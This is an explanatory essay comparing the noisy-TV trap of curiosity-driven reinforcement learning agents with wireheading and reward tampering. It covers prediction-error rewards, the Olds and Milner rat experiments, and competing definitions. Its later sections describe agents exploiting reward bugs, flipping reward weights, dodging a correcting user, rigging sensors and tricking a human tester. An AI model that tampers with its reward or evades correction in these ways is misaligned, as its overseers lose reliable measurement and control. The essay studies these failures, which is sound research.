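# Is a curiosity agent stuck on a noisy TV wireheading? Curiosity traps and reward tampering compared

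## Curiosity rewards and wireheading: the background

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much as it can of a numerical signal, the reward. Two failures of such agents look alike. In the noisy-TV problem, an agent rewarded for failing to predict what it will see next finds a source of pure noise, such as a television showing static, and stays in front of it. In wireheading, an agent gets its reward by acting on the mechanism that measures or delivers it, and the task the reward stood for goes undone. The term "wireheading" goes back to experiments in the 1950s on rats with wires in their brains. Whether the noisy-TV problem is a case of wireheading depends on how each failure works.

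### Agents, policies and returns

At each step, a reinforcement learning agent receives an observation (such as the current frame of a video game), takes an action, and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on observations. In most current systems, the policy is a neural network that outputs a probability for each available action, and training adjusts the network's weights so that actions followed by more reward become more likely.

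The agent's objective is the return, which is the sum of all the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The designer sets the discount factor $\gamma$ a little below 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that lies a hundred steps ahead adds about 0.37 to the return; at 0.999 it adds about 0.90. A reward of 1 on every step, forever, gives a return of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$. An agent that maximises return will therefore prefer this endless series of small rewards to a single reward of 50, regardless of what the rewards are for.

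### Why designers add a second reward

An arcade game with a running score rewards an agent often, but many tasks give a reward only once, at the end. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) uses one such task, built on the game Doom. The agent moves through nine rooms joined by corridors and has four actions (forward, left, right, nothing). It receives a reward of 1 for reaching a vest and zero for everything else. From the farthest room, the best route takes about 350 steps. At a discount factor of 0.99, the reward is worth only about 0.03 at the start of that route, even to an agent that already knows the way. An agent that doesn't know the way has to find the vest by chance. Until it does, every reward it receives is zero, so training has no basis for favoring one action over another.

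This happens in practice. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained one agent on the goal reward alone in a simulated maze, also of nine rooms, and it did not find the goal in any trial. The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge is harder, because its rewards are hundreds of steps apart even under optimal play.

A designer could write a denser reward, with points for every bit of progress, but this requires knowing what progress looks like and is notoriously hard to get right. The alternative is to reward the agent for exploring. Researchers call the reward for the task extrinsic, and a reward that the agent's own program generates intrinsic. They usually add the two, $r_t = e_t + i_t$, where $e_t$ is the extrinsic reward and $i_t$ is the intrinsic reward, also called an exploration bonus. In the nine-room maze, an agent that received the goal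 reward plus an intrinsic reward typically ended up reaching the goal every time.

The simplest intrinsic reward is based on visit counts. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards et al., 2018) gives an example from earlier work, $i_t = 1/\sqrt{n_t(s)}$, where $n_t(s)$ is the number of times the agent has visited state $s$. The reward is 1 on the first visit and 0.1 on the hundredth. Counting works poorly when observations are images, because an agent moving through a three-dimensional world hardly ever sees exactly the same image twice, so almost every image counts as new. One possible substitute for the count is the agent's prediction error.

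### The prediction-error reward

The idea is that an agent should be good at predicting what it has seen often and bad at predicting what it has not. So the designer gives the agent a second learned model, the predictor, which takes the current observation and the chosen action and forecasts the next observation. When the next observation arrives, the program compares it with the forecast, and the size of the miss is the reward. In the form that Pathak and colleagues use, writing $x_t$ for the observation and $a_t$ for the action at step $t$:

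$$r^i_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\bigl\lVert \hat\phi(x_{t+1}) - \phi(x_{t+1}) \bigr\rVert_2^2, \qquad \hat\phi(x_{t+1}) = f(\phi(x_t), a_t)$$

Here $f$ is the predictor, $\eta$ is a positive scaling factor, and $\phi$ turns an image into a shorter list of numbers, its features. The double bars stand for the distance between two such lists, so the reward is proportional to the squared distance between the predicted and actual features of the next observation. Suppose the predictor forecasts the features (0.2, 0.9, 0.1) and the actual values are (0.2, 0.4, 0.1). The lists differ by 0.5 in one place, so the squared distance is 0.25, and with $\eta = 1$ the agent earns 0.125. If the forecast is perfect, the agent earns nothing. The survey *Pretraining in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the same expression as its concrete example of a curiosity reward.

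In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues start from a more general quantity, surprisal, which is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the predictor gave to what then happened. Surprisal is near zero when $p$ is close to 1 and large when $p$ is very small. If the predictor's forecast is a bell curve of fixed width around its best guess, surprisal reduces to the formula's squared distance, up to constants, so the reward measures surprise in a fairly literal sense.

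The model predicts features because raw pixels make a bad target. Pathak and colleagues give the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. No model will predict the pixel position of each leaf correctly, so the error stays high, although the leaves do not matter for anything the agent does. They call the result an "artificial curiosity trap". To avoid it, they train $\phi$ on a side task, using the images before and after an action to predict which action the agent took. Nothing in this task trains the features to encode things that neither affect the agent nor are affected by it. Burda and colleagues found that even a network with random, frozen weights works reasonably well as $\phi$ in many games.

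The predictor trains while the agent acts, on the steps the agent takes, and learns to minimize the same squared distance that the policy is trained to maximize. This opposition is deliberate. The agent gets a large reward on its first trip down a corridor, but the predictor then learns the corridor, so the next trip yields less and the agent has to go somewhere else to keep its reward high. The reward function therefore changes throughout training, and the reward for any particular place should fall.

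Burda and colleagues trained agents on this reward alone in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. With features from the action-guessing task, the curious agents scored more points than an agent acting at random in 75% of the Atari games. In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, the remaining pattern gets more complicated as more bricks disappear, and losing the last life resets the wall to a pattern the predictor already knows. The agent therefore finds more surprises by staying alive and hitting bricks, which also earns points. In some games the curious agent did worse than the random one, because the events that earned points were not the surprising ones. The designer uses surprise as a sign that there is something to learn, but the two do not always occur together.

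The word "curiosity" can mislead here. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (Ady, Shariff and colleagues, 2022) surveys human and animal curiosity, particularly what psychologists call specific curiosity, the desire for a particular piece of information. One of its properties is that it stops when the person finds out. The formula above includes no particular piece of information and no condition for stopping. Its reward fades if, and only if, the predictor improves.

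### The noisy TV

Suppose an agent with this reward is exploring a building and finds a television showing random static. The predictor trains on thousands of frames but never learns to forecast the next one, because each frame is unrelated to the one before. The television's reward therefore stays high, while the rest of the building gives less reward with each visit. The policy that maximises return goes to the television and stays there. Pathak and colleagues credit the example of white noise on a screen to a 2010 paper by Jürgen Schmidhuber, who had worked on curiosity in machines since the early 1990s. Other unpredictable things would work too. Burda and colleagues give the example of a coin flip in their distillation paper, and Quartz, which interviewed Harri Edwards, one of the researchers, about the thought experiment, suggested light shimmering off a waterfall. The large-scale study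 tested the idea by putting a television in the nine-room maze, where it drastically slowed the agents' learning.

### The rat and the lever

In 1953 James Olds, a psychologist with a fresh doctorate, joined Donald Hebb's laboratory at McGill University, where Peter Milner was a graduate student. Olds wanted to know whether an animal would seek or avoid a mild current in the part of the midbrain that controls sleep and waking. Thompson (1999), in *James Olds*, a memoir, reprints Olds's own account of what followed. In one rat the electrode missed its target. The rat was in a large box with corners labelled A to D, and received a small shock to the brain whenever it went to corner A. It kept going back to corner A. The next day it seemed keener still. Olds and his colleagues first assumed "that the stimulus must provoke curiosity", and only further tests on the same animal changed their minds.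 By giving a shock for each step in the right direction they could steer the rat to almost any spot in the box. Then they kept food from it for 24 hours and put it on a T-shaped track with mash at both ends and the current halfway down the right arm. The rat ran to the halfway point and stopped, and never went on to the food. (No one established exactly where that first electrode sat; according to *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, X-ray images put it in or near the septal area, a region in the middle of the brain.)

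Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, then let rats turn on the current themselves by pressing a lever in a box. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, each press sent current into the brain for the first three hours, and the lever did nothing for the next thirty minutes. The experimenters compared the share of time the rat spent pressing in each period to tell whether it was pressing for the current or just liked pressing the lever. The first animal that Olds tried in such a box pressed about once every five seconds. When he cut the current, it pressed about seven more times and went to sleep.

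Later experiments showed that rats would press the lever to exhaustion with some electrode placements but not with others. Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, reports rates of up to 7,000 presses an hour at the most effective sites. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. Well-fed rats crossed a floor that gave painful shocks to the feet to reach the lever, and put up with more pain than rats did for food after a day without eating. They also learned a maze to get the current, which is evidence against the idea that it only set off a compulsive movement of the paw. Of 76 electrodes in one early experiment, 36 produced repeated pressing, 11 produced avoidance and 29 had no motivational effect. Rats with electrodes farther forward in the brain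 slowed down considerably when they had the lever all day, as though they had had enough.

Olds concluded that the current excites cells that normally carry the effect of rewards such as food and sex. If so, the rat gets the signal that food usually causes, without the food.

### From the rat to the machine

This makes the rat a natural analogy for a worry about artificial agents. A designer who wants a clean floor sets up a reward that rises as the floor gets cleaner, and trains the agent to maximise it. The reward the agent receives, called the observed reward, can differ from the intended reward, which would express what the designer wants. The two normally move together, but an agent with enough freedom of action might find a way to raise only the observed reward, such as covering the camera that looks for dirt, writing to the memory where the score is stored, or taking control of the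 button a human supervisor uses to give approval. If such an action is available and yields more reward than cleaning, the agent maximises return by taking it, even if it has no internal fault.

*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, a short note by Hibbard (2013), compares the rat with a reinforcement learning agent that has a delusion box, a device imagined by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau in 2011 that alters what the agent observes. The rat raised its reward by pressing a lever that sent current to its brain's reward centre, and the agent can likewise act to raise its observed reward. Hibbard considers the analogy precise. Other authors define wireheading differently, some restricting it to the reward mechanism and some including more. The rat fits the stricter definitions awkwardly, because the experimenters implanted the wire and built the lever, and the rat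 only pressed it.

The agent watching static has a lot in common with that rat. Its reward comes from its own predictor, which is part of its program, much as the rat's came from part of its brain. It can keep collecting reward as long as it is left running, without achieving anything the reward was meant to encourage. But the noise reaches the agent through the same camera as everything else. The predictor really is wrong about the next frame, the program measures the error correctly, and the designer did write a rule that rewards error. So is the agent doing what the rat did, or is it just following the reward rule as written?

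## How a noisy TV traps a curious agent

A curious agent's predictor can be wrong about the next observation either because it hasn't yet learned how this part of the world behaves or because this part of the world is unpredictable. The prediction-error reward depends only on the size of the error, so it is the same in both cases. Unpredictable observations therefore keep producing small rewards, and these add up in the agent's return, which is enough to trap it.

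### The part of the error that learning removes

Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, use a standard decomposition of squared error. Let $y$ be the next observation (a single number, for simplicity), $\bar y$ its average given the current observation and action, and $\hat y$ the forecast, which depends on the data the predictor happened to train on. On average,

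$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(y-\hat y)^2\bigr] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(y-\bar y)^2\bigr]}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\bigl(\mathbb{E}[\hat y]-\bar y\bigr)^2}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat y-\mathbb{E}[\hat y])^2\bigr]}_{\text{variance}}$$

The noise term measures how much the outcome varies around its own average. No forecast can reduce it, so researchers call it irreducible, or aleatoric, uncertainty. Bias arises when the network cannot represent the right answer or its training does not find it. Variance comes from chance differences in which data a limited sample contains, and it shrinks as more data arrives.

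If a coin flip counts as 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the average is 0.5. Every outcome lies 0.5 away from it, so the noise, measured as squared error, is 0.25. A predictor that has seen four flips, three of them heads, might forecast 0.75. Its squared error is then 0.0625 on heads and 0.5625 on tails, or 0.3125 on average, which is the 0.25 of noise plus 0.0625 due to the small sample. After a thousand flips, the forecast is close to 0.5 and the error due to the small sample has almost gone, but the 0.25 of noise remains.

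Mavor-Parker and colleagues argue that a curious agent should seek out large values of the variance term, because more experience would remove that error. However, the agent can measure only the total on the left-hand side, which noise or bias can make large even when hardly any variance is left.

### Why a perfect predictor still pays

Surprisal, the quantity that Burda and colleagues start from, splits in a similar way. With logarithms to base 2 it comes in bits, and a fair coin flip carries one bit. Let $p(x)$ be the true probability of the next observation $x$, and $q(x)$ the probability the predictor gave it. The expected reward is

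$$\mathbb{E}[-\log_2 q(x)] = \underbrace{\sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{1}{p(x)}}_{\text{entropy}} + \underbrace{\sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}}_{\text{predictor's remaining ignorance}}$$

The first sum is the entropy of the transition, which is larger the more evenly the probability spreads over many possible observations. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predictor's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative and is zero when $q$ equals $p$, so even with a perfect predictor, the agent still gets a reward equal to the entropy. Burda and colleagues conclude that the agent will seek out the transitions with the highest entropy.

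Suppose a building contains a television with 16 channels, each a different still picture, which switches to a random channel on every step. The untrained predictor treats 256 pictures as equally likely, so the first picture on the screen has a surprisal of 8 bits, as does the first view of a new room. The room will look the same next time, so its entropy is zero, and once the predictor has learned it (assume one look is enough), the agent gets no more reward for looking at it. For the television, 4 of the 8 bits come from not knowing which 16 pictures it can show, and training removes them. The other 4 bits are the entropy, $\log_2 16$, and the agent receives them as reward on every step for as long as it watches.

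At a discount factor of 0.99, 4 bits a step for ever add up to $4/(1-0.99) = 400$ bits. Now give the agent a generous alternative: an endless row of new rooms, five steps apart, each paying its 8 bits once. Their return is

$$8 + 8\gamma^5 + 8\gamma^{10} + \dots = \frac{8}{1-0.99^5} \approx 163$$

or 155 if the first room is itself five steps away. Call it 160. The television is worth two and a half times as much, although every room teaches the predictor something and the television soon teaches it nothing. To draw level, the rooms would have to come every second step, or pay about 20 bits each. And no real building goes on for ever. Nine rooms at 8 bits hold 72 bits in all.

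The comparison depends on how far ahead the agent looks. At a discount factor of 0.5, the rooms are worth about 8.3 bits and the television 8, so a short-sighted agent explores. The television becomes worth more than the rooms at a factor of about 0.52, and designers usually choose values far above that. The noise also has to provide enough reward. At 0.99, a coin the agent can flip on every step is worth 100 bits, less than the endless rooms but more than any building the agent has already learned.

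Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, prove that a noisy display can trap an agent that maximises surprisal, however patient the agent is. Their agent faces a machine with an alarm that rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. At the start it chooses between two permanent modes. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then leaves a display switched off. Play keeps the display running and reveals nothing about the alarm. In play mode, the agent's buttons set the digit on the display and chance sets its colour, by a rule the agent knows in advance. Under the paper's starting beliefs, the first observation carries 2 bits of surprisal in either mode. After that, the running display adds one bit on every other step and the dark one adds nothing. The agent therefore skips the inspection at every discount factor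 between 0 and 1. The extra surprisal comes from chance, since the agent already has a perfect model of the display. Laurent Orseau and colleagues had noted this pull towards noise in 2013. The proof concerns the best possible policy for that reward, which a given training run may not find.

Working systems mostly use squared distances between features instead of bits, which changes which noise gives the most reward. The permanent reward is then the scatter of the features around their average, so two channels with very different features can give more reward than sixteen channels to which the network assigns similar features.

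### Unpredictable without being random

The trap doesn't require real randomness. Burda and colleagues list three other causes that "can lead to exactly the same problem": a poor learning algorithm, an impoverished model class, and partial observability, where the agent sees only part of what determines the next observation.

A pseudo-random number generator computes each number from the previous one with a fixed formula. If a screen displays its output, anyone with the formula and the starting number could predict every frame exactly. A neural network trained on the frames will almost certainly never find the formula, so for this agent the screen is as unpredictable as static. Partial observation has the same effect when someone shuffles a deck of cards behind the agent's back and then turns them up one by one. The order is settled before the first card appears, but the agent can't see it.

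The leaves in the breeze that Pathak and colleagues used as an example probably belong here too, since their motion follows physical law but is far too intricate for the predictor. Burda and colleagues found something similar when they compared feature types. Agents whose predictors had to forecast raw pixels did badly in every environment in that comparison, which the researchers attributed to the difficulty of modelling pixels and to errors that small, irrelevant details may dominate.

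Bhaskara and Wang (2026) make the same point about the limits of the network in *Curiosity-Critic*. In theory, the error that remains after endless training is pure noise. A real predictor has finite capacity and training time, so its remaining error also includes everything it could not learn, which is the bias in the decomposition above. Whether something is a noisy TV therefore depends on the agent's predictor. A larger predictor would free the agent from some traps, such as a complicated but regular machine, but not from a television showing true static.

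### The maze with a television

Burda and colleagues tested the thought experiment by building it. To the nine-room maze in which curiosity had helped agents find the goal, they added a television and an action that switches it to a random channel. The agent starts in the room farthest from the goal and gets a reward for reaching the goal as well as the curiosity reward.

Burda and colleagues ran the experiment with random, frozen features and with inverse-dynamics features, which are trained on guessing the agent's action. The television drastically slowed learning with both, but they note that if the runs went on long enough, the agents sometimes ended up reaching the goal consistently.

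They don't explain these recoveries. Plausibly, a policy that still acts partly at random sometimes leaves the television, and an agent that happens to reach the goal several times learns that the goal is worth more. An agent with curiosity as its only reward would not have the goal's reward to draw it away. The experiment shows that a television can hold an agent long enough to matter, but it is weaker evidence that the agent stays for ever.

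Burda and colleagues report that they did not observe the noisy-TV effect in their games, so they designed an environment to show it. In two-player Pong, where one curious agent controlled both paddles, the rallies grew so long that the game emulator reached a limit. It then began cycling through random background colours and stopped responding to the agent's moves. They describe this as a crash and do not suggest that the colours had attracted the agent to that state.

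### Why the remote control defeats the features

Random features don't protect the agent from a noisy TV, because a frozen random network still passes on a scrambled version of whatever is on the screen. Inverse-dynamics features fail too, because of how they learn, even though Pathak and colleagues introduced them to keep the agent from staring at moving leaves.

The network $\phi$ separately converts the images before and after the action into features, and a second network compares the two sets of features to guess the action. The features can leave out leaves, which don't help with the guess. But if the agent has a remote control, a changed picture on the screen most likely means that the agent pressed the button, so the screen becomes one of the best clues to the action. To detect the change, the second network needs features that differ between channels, so $\phi$ has to encode something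 about which channel is on. The predictor then has to forecast those features. Given the button press, it can predict that the channel will change, but not which channel will come up. The prediction error therefore returns, and the agent can now produce it at any time by pressing the button.

Burda and colleagues describe the general fault similarly, writing that an agent that is itself the source of the randomness "can reward itself without making any actual progress". The mechanism is the same whether the agent presses the button or only watches static. Whether pressing the button counts as tampering is a separate question that depends on how tampering is defined.

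Mavor-Parker and colleagues reproduced the failure in grid worlds of four and six rooms. Without a television, an ordinary prediction-error agent explored about as well as their agent, which subtracts an estimate of the noise from the reward. With a television that responded to the agent's actions, only their agent explored much.

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) distinguishes state noise, where the television is already on, from action-triggered noise, where the agent holds the remote. Features that leave out what the agent cannot affect should in principle handle state noise, but they don't do so reliably. In the maze experiments of *End-to-End Autonomous Exploration with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Intrinsic Motivation*, the agent's view included a small screen of 21 by 21 random pixels that changed at every step, whatever the agent did. The performance of Pathak and colleagues'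 agent still deteriorated, and by more than that of the study's own method, which relies on the agent's memory of what it has observed. Although encoding the static does not help $\phi$ in training, nothing in training forces $\phi$ to discard it.

### From 1991 to language-model agents

The noisy-TV problem and a proposed fix were in print in 1991, before the problem had that name and before any of the deep-learning work. Schmidhuber (1991), in *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers*, rewarded an agent in proportion to its model's prediction error. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) describes an agent that seeks out situations where it expects to learn something. Its reward follows the change in the reliability of the model's predictions over time, an early form of learning progress. Schmidhuber criticised earlier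 systems for not modelling how reliable their predictions were in uncertain environments, and tested the new agent in an artificial environment with chance built in. Mavor-Parker and colleagues trace the noisy-TV problem to these two papers, and credit Pathak and colleagues with reviving interest in one-step prediction error in 2017.

Bhaskara and Wang define an ideal curiosity reward as the current error minus the error that will remain when learning is finished. Using the raw error as the reward treats that remainder as zero, which is correct in a fully deterministic world that the predictor can learn completely. In such a world, an agent trained on the 1991 reward or its descendants would have no noisy TV to get stuck on.

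Hou and colleagues consider the problem still open because telling reducible from irreducible uncertainty takes either strong assumptions about the environment or a lot of data, so noise dominates early exploration. *Online Reward-Punishment Learning from Fixed-Channel Perceptual Event Streams without Environment Rewards* (2026) describes the preference for unpredictable observations as a central trap of prediction-error curiosity. In a grid world with both learnable and random transitions, Bhaskara and Wang found that agents rewarded for raw prediction error trained a less accurate model, and more slowly, than agents whose reward subtracted an estimate of the noise. Some curious agents avoid the trap. In *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026), an agent whose reward came from learned temporal representations covered an entire 256-by-256 grid that contained a noisy region.

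The researchers added the noise deliberately in all of these experiments, so the experiments are useful for testing a reward but give little evidence of how often a curious agent would run into a noisy TV by accident. Burda and colleagues saw no such trap in 48 Atari games, which suggests that it may be rare in environments designed to be played. It would probably be more common outdoors, where there are leaves, water and passing traffic.

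For agents built on language models, the word "curiosity" has partly changed meaning. The position paper *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) names the noisy TV as a well-known difficulty of prediction-error rewards, but its main complaint is that several methods presented as curiosity-driven compute the bonus from the model's own output. One uses perplexity, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the words it produced. Such a bonus involves no forecast of the environment, so a television could not hold the agent in the usual way. But it does reward varied output whether or not the agent learns anything, which resembles a noisy TV with a remote control, with the model's own sampling as the source of noise.

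Some language-model systems do predict the environment. Amayuelas and colleagues describe one, WorldLLM, that keeps a set of plain-language hypotheses about how its environment will respond. Of the intrinsic rewards its developers tried, prediction error worked best, and a learning-progress variant did worse because progress was hard to estimate. Prediction error is therefore still in use despite its known flaw, and in some settings it is the better choice.

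### People and randomness

Researchers have long believed that people do not fall for the noisy TV, since nobody watches static for long. Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, using a maze of pictures. Participants saw one picture at a time and clicked one of three disks to move to another. A path of six pictures led to a goal worth money. From the fourth picture, one disk led into a region of 50 other pictures, which served as the noisy TV. There, two of the disks led to another of the 50 pictures at random, and the third always led back to the path.

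Each participant had to reach a goal five times and knew there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs. The maze almost always led to the same goal, and the researchers varied its value between groups. People who had found the 2-franc goal had good reason to keep looking, unlike those who had found the 4-franc goal.

The 57 participants in the analysis spent a larger share of their time in the random region during the second half of their first search than during the first half. In the 2-franc group, searches did not get shorter over the four later rounds, although an ideal information-seeking agent would have worked out that there was nothing more to learn in the region. Some people in the 4-franc group also kept going back there. Being lost doesn't explain this well, because when participants drew a map of the maze afterwards, at least 75% of them got each link on the main path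 right.

Modirshanechi and colleagues then tested which intrinsic reward best reproduced people's choices. They fitted learning algorithms that sought novelty (pictures seen rarely so far), information gain, surprise, or no intrinsic reward at all. Novelty fitted best by a wide margin, and by the fifth round it predicted more than 60% of individual clicks, against 33% for guessing. Surprise, the closest of these to the prediction-error reward, fitted worse. So people behaved rather like the agents in the maze, but probably for a different reason. The researchers also warn that a model can fit well without describing what happens in people's heads.

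Other experiments point to other drives. Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, in *Merits of Curiosity*, list human studies in which surprise, information gain or the rate of progress best explained behaviour, and suggest that the best explanation depends on the task. Hou and colleagues cite evidence that people track their own learning progress, which would protect them from noise. Modirshanechi and colleagues point out that their participants were in effect switching between channels that each showed something new. This is closer to scrolling through videos on a phone than to watching static, so their result does not contradict the old belief about static.

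The study's exclusions are another reason for caution about how strong the attraction is. The researchers excluded four people who took more than three times their group's average number of clicks in the later rounds, judging that they were not paying attention. Three of the four were in the 4-franc group, which had nothing left to look for. If anyone in the study got stuck as the maze agents did, it may well have been one of them.

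## What counts as reward tampering, tested on six cases

An agent stuck watching static collects reward without achieving anything, but so do many agents that nobody would call wireheaded. Researchers use several terms for the ways a reward can go wrong, and not always consistently. The broadest is reward hacking. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of an agent that finds a buffer overflow in its reward function (a bug that lets data spill into memory it should not reach) and exploits it for an extremely high reward. To the agent, the bug is part of the environment and exploiting it is a legitimate way to earn reward. Whether this counts as cheating therefore depends on what the designer wanted and how the designer meant the reward to reach the agent.

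### Gaming and tampering

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) defines reward tampering as inappropriately influencing the reward process. This process consists of the reward function (usually a program on a nearby computer), the sensors that feed it, and any means the user has of updating it. The definition excludes reward gaming, in which an agent leaves the process alone but scores highly in a way the designer didn't want.

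One form of tampering is aimed at the reward function itself. In their running example, an agent pushes diamonds and rocks around a grid, and its task is to bring diamonds, but no rocks, to a goal area. Two squares of the grid hold the weights that the reward function uses:

$$R_t = w^{\text{diamond}}_t \cdot (\text{diamonds in goal area}) + w^{\text{rock}}_t \cdot (\text{rocks in goal area})$$

The designer wants weights of 1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but the program starts with the wrong ones and rewards rocks instead. A user on another square corrects the weights when the agent passes. The agent can also flip a weight by walking onto its square. If it sets both weights to 1 and pushes one diamond and two rocks into the goal area, the observed reward is 3 but the intended reward is −1.

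The definition depends on conditions that the user assumes hold, perhaps without stating them. The user hopes that under these conditions the implemented reward function will match the intended one, either immediately or after some corrections. The agent tampers with the reward function if it influences that function by causing one of the conditions to fail. In the grid, the conditions are that the agent does not walk around the user and does not step on the squares that hold the weights. An agent that merely walks a detour to avoid the user is therefore tampering.

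An agent can also tamper with the reward function's input, so that a correct function gets false information. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver. The bug makes the car appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving. The relation between the input and the world normally varies, as it does whenever the agent turns its head. The agent tampers when it pushes that relation outside the range the designer intended.

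They define this relation using only the features of the world that matter to the task, because a camera's relation to the world as a whole stays the same even when the agent holds up a photograph of a diamond. The camera still shows whatever is in front of it, but its relation to the actual diamonds has changed.

The terms are not used entirely consistently. Everitt and colleagues set gaming aside at the start, but later describe input tampering as one variety of it, in which the reward function gives the wrong reward because its input has been tampered with. In the other varieties, the function assigns too much reward to some states and the agent goes to them. A comment under the forum post *Defining AI wireheading* has a neater scheme, which uses reward hacking as the general term, gaming for exploiting a flaw in the process that computes the reward, and tampering for modifying that process.

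Everitt and colleagues add that nobody can detect reward function tampering from a standard model of an agent and its environment, which lists states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving between states. A square that holds a weight is no different from any other square until someone labels it as part of the reward function.

### Definitions of wireheading

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, represent wireheading as a gap between two numbers. A principal, such as the judge at a chess game, looks at the state of the world $s$ and issues an inner reward $\check r = u^*(s)$, where $u^*$ is the true utility function. The agent receives only the observed reward,

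$$r = d_s(\check r),$$

where $d_s$ is a delusion function that stands for whatever happened to the signal on the way. In an undisturbed state, it returns the inner reward unchanged. If the chess agent has rigged its sensor to report a win every time, it returns 1 whatever the judge decided. Everitt and Hutter also assume that no such disturbance arises unless the agent deliberately brings it about.

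Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, model the agent's situation as a causal graph. In the textbook model, the agent's actions affect only the state of the world. A real agent is part of the world, so its actions can also affect its observations, its reward, and the functions that produce them. If its reward depends on its beliefs, it can also change those beliefs or the rule that updates them. Under their definition, an agent that acts on any of these additional nodes is wireheading. Majha and colleagues informally describe wireheading as corrupting the agent's internal structure to get maximal reward without solving the designer's goal, but their formal definition doesn't mention goals. As they acknowledge, it may therefore include some desirable cases, such as an agent that improves its own way of observing.

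*Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder* (Armstrong, 2019) argues that whether an AI is wireheading depends on its intended goal. It imagines an AI that gets its reward when a human tester presses a button, and tricks the tester into pressing it. This looks like a clear case of wireheading, but if the tester is a meddlesome inspector whom the AI's owners want out of the way, the same program is doing exactly what they want.

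*Defining AI wireheading* describes a weather-controlling AI that is rewarded for raising air pressure. The AI is wireheading if it rewrites its reward counter, seizes the world's barometers, or builds a small dome around each barometer and pumps in extra air. If it fills the whole atmosphere with carbon dioxide to raise the pressure, it has failed its designers, but in the article's view, it is probably not wireheading. The article defines wireheading as manipulating a narrow measurement channel, instead of moving towards the goal, so that the channel no longer measures the goal as it was meant to. "Narrow" means much smaller than the thing measured, as a barometer is much smaller than the atmosphere. The article accepts that there will be borderline cases, since the domes could grow and merge until one covered the planet.

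Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, use a condition on probabilities. Let $O(o \mid s', a)$ be the chance of observing $o$ after action $a$ has led to the new state $s'$. An action is task-focused if

$$O(o \mid s', a) = O(o \mid s'),$$

which means that once the new state is settled, the action makes no further difference to what the agent observes. The agent wireheads when it picks an action outside the task-focused set in order to exploit the observation. They treat wireheading as a subset of reward hacking and separate the two by remedy. Ordinary reward hacking calls for a better reward function, and wireheading calls for a system in which the agent cannot control its reward signal.

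The forum post *Clarifying wireheading terminology* uses "wireheading" most narrowly, only for tampering with the reward signal as it enters the learning algorithm, for instance by setting the register that stores it. AISafety.info's *What is wireheading* uses the word most broadly, for any case where the agent or something else stimulates the reward mechanism directly, instead of the agent achieving its goals in the world.

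### The argument that the television-watcher wireheads

The case against the curious agent has three premises:

1. Its reward comes from its own predictor.
2. In front of the television, that reward no longer tracks learning.
3. Getting reward by a route that cuts the signal from its purpose is wireheading.

If all three conditions hold, the agent is wireheading. The reward comes from the agent's own predictor, but this is also true when the agent explores an empty corridor, so it can't distinguish the noisy TV case from ordinary exploration.

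The claim about learning holds once the predictor has learned the sixteen-channel television, because the 4 bits of reward the agent still receives at each step come from chance alone. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) concludes that a prediction-error reward gives the agent an incentive to follow a "reward-hacking policy" of watching the screen.

The words "no longer" are a little unfair, though. The reward measured error all along, and nothing broke when the agent arrived.

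The boat race is a hard case for the remaining premise, about cutting the signal from its purpose. In 2016, Amodei and Clark trained an agent on a boat-racing game, and it found a small lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly, collecting points while losing every race. The points were meant to encourage racing, but the agent got them without racing, so it was wireheading if cutting the signal from its purpose is enough.

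Few researchers who define wireheading count the boat as an example. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, list it as reward misspecification and reserve "wireheading" for an agent that hijacks its reward channel. Majha and colleagues call the boat a classic example of specification gaming, in which the agent exploits flaws in the design of the reward function. They conjecture that specification gaming and wireheading are the only two ways an agent's goals can diverge from its designer's. Armstrong thinks the boat is probably not wireheading. A broader definition would include it. One commenter under Armstrong's 2019 post uses "wirehead" as shorthand for any gap between a measurement and the goal behind it, which is Goodhart's law. But the word then covers nearly every badly chosen reward, and a designer can no longer tell from it whether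 to rewrite the reward function or protect it.

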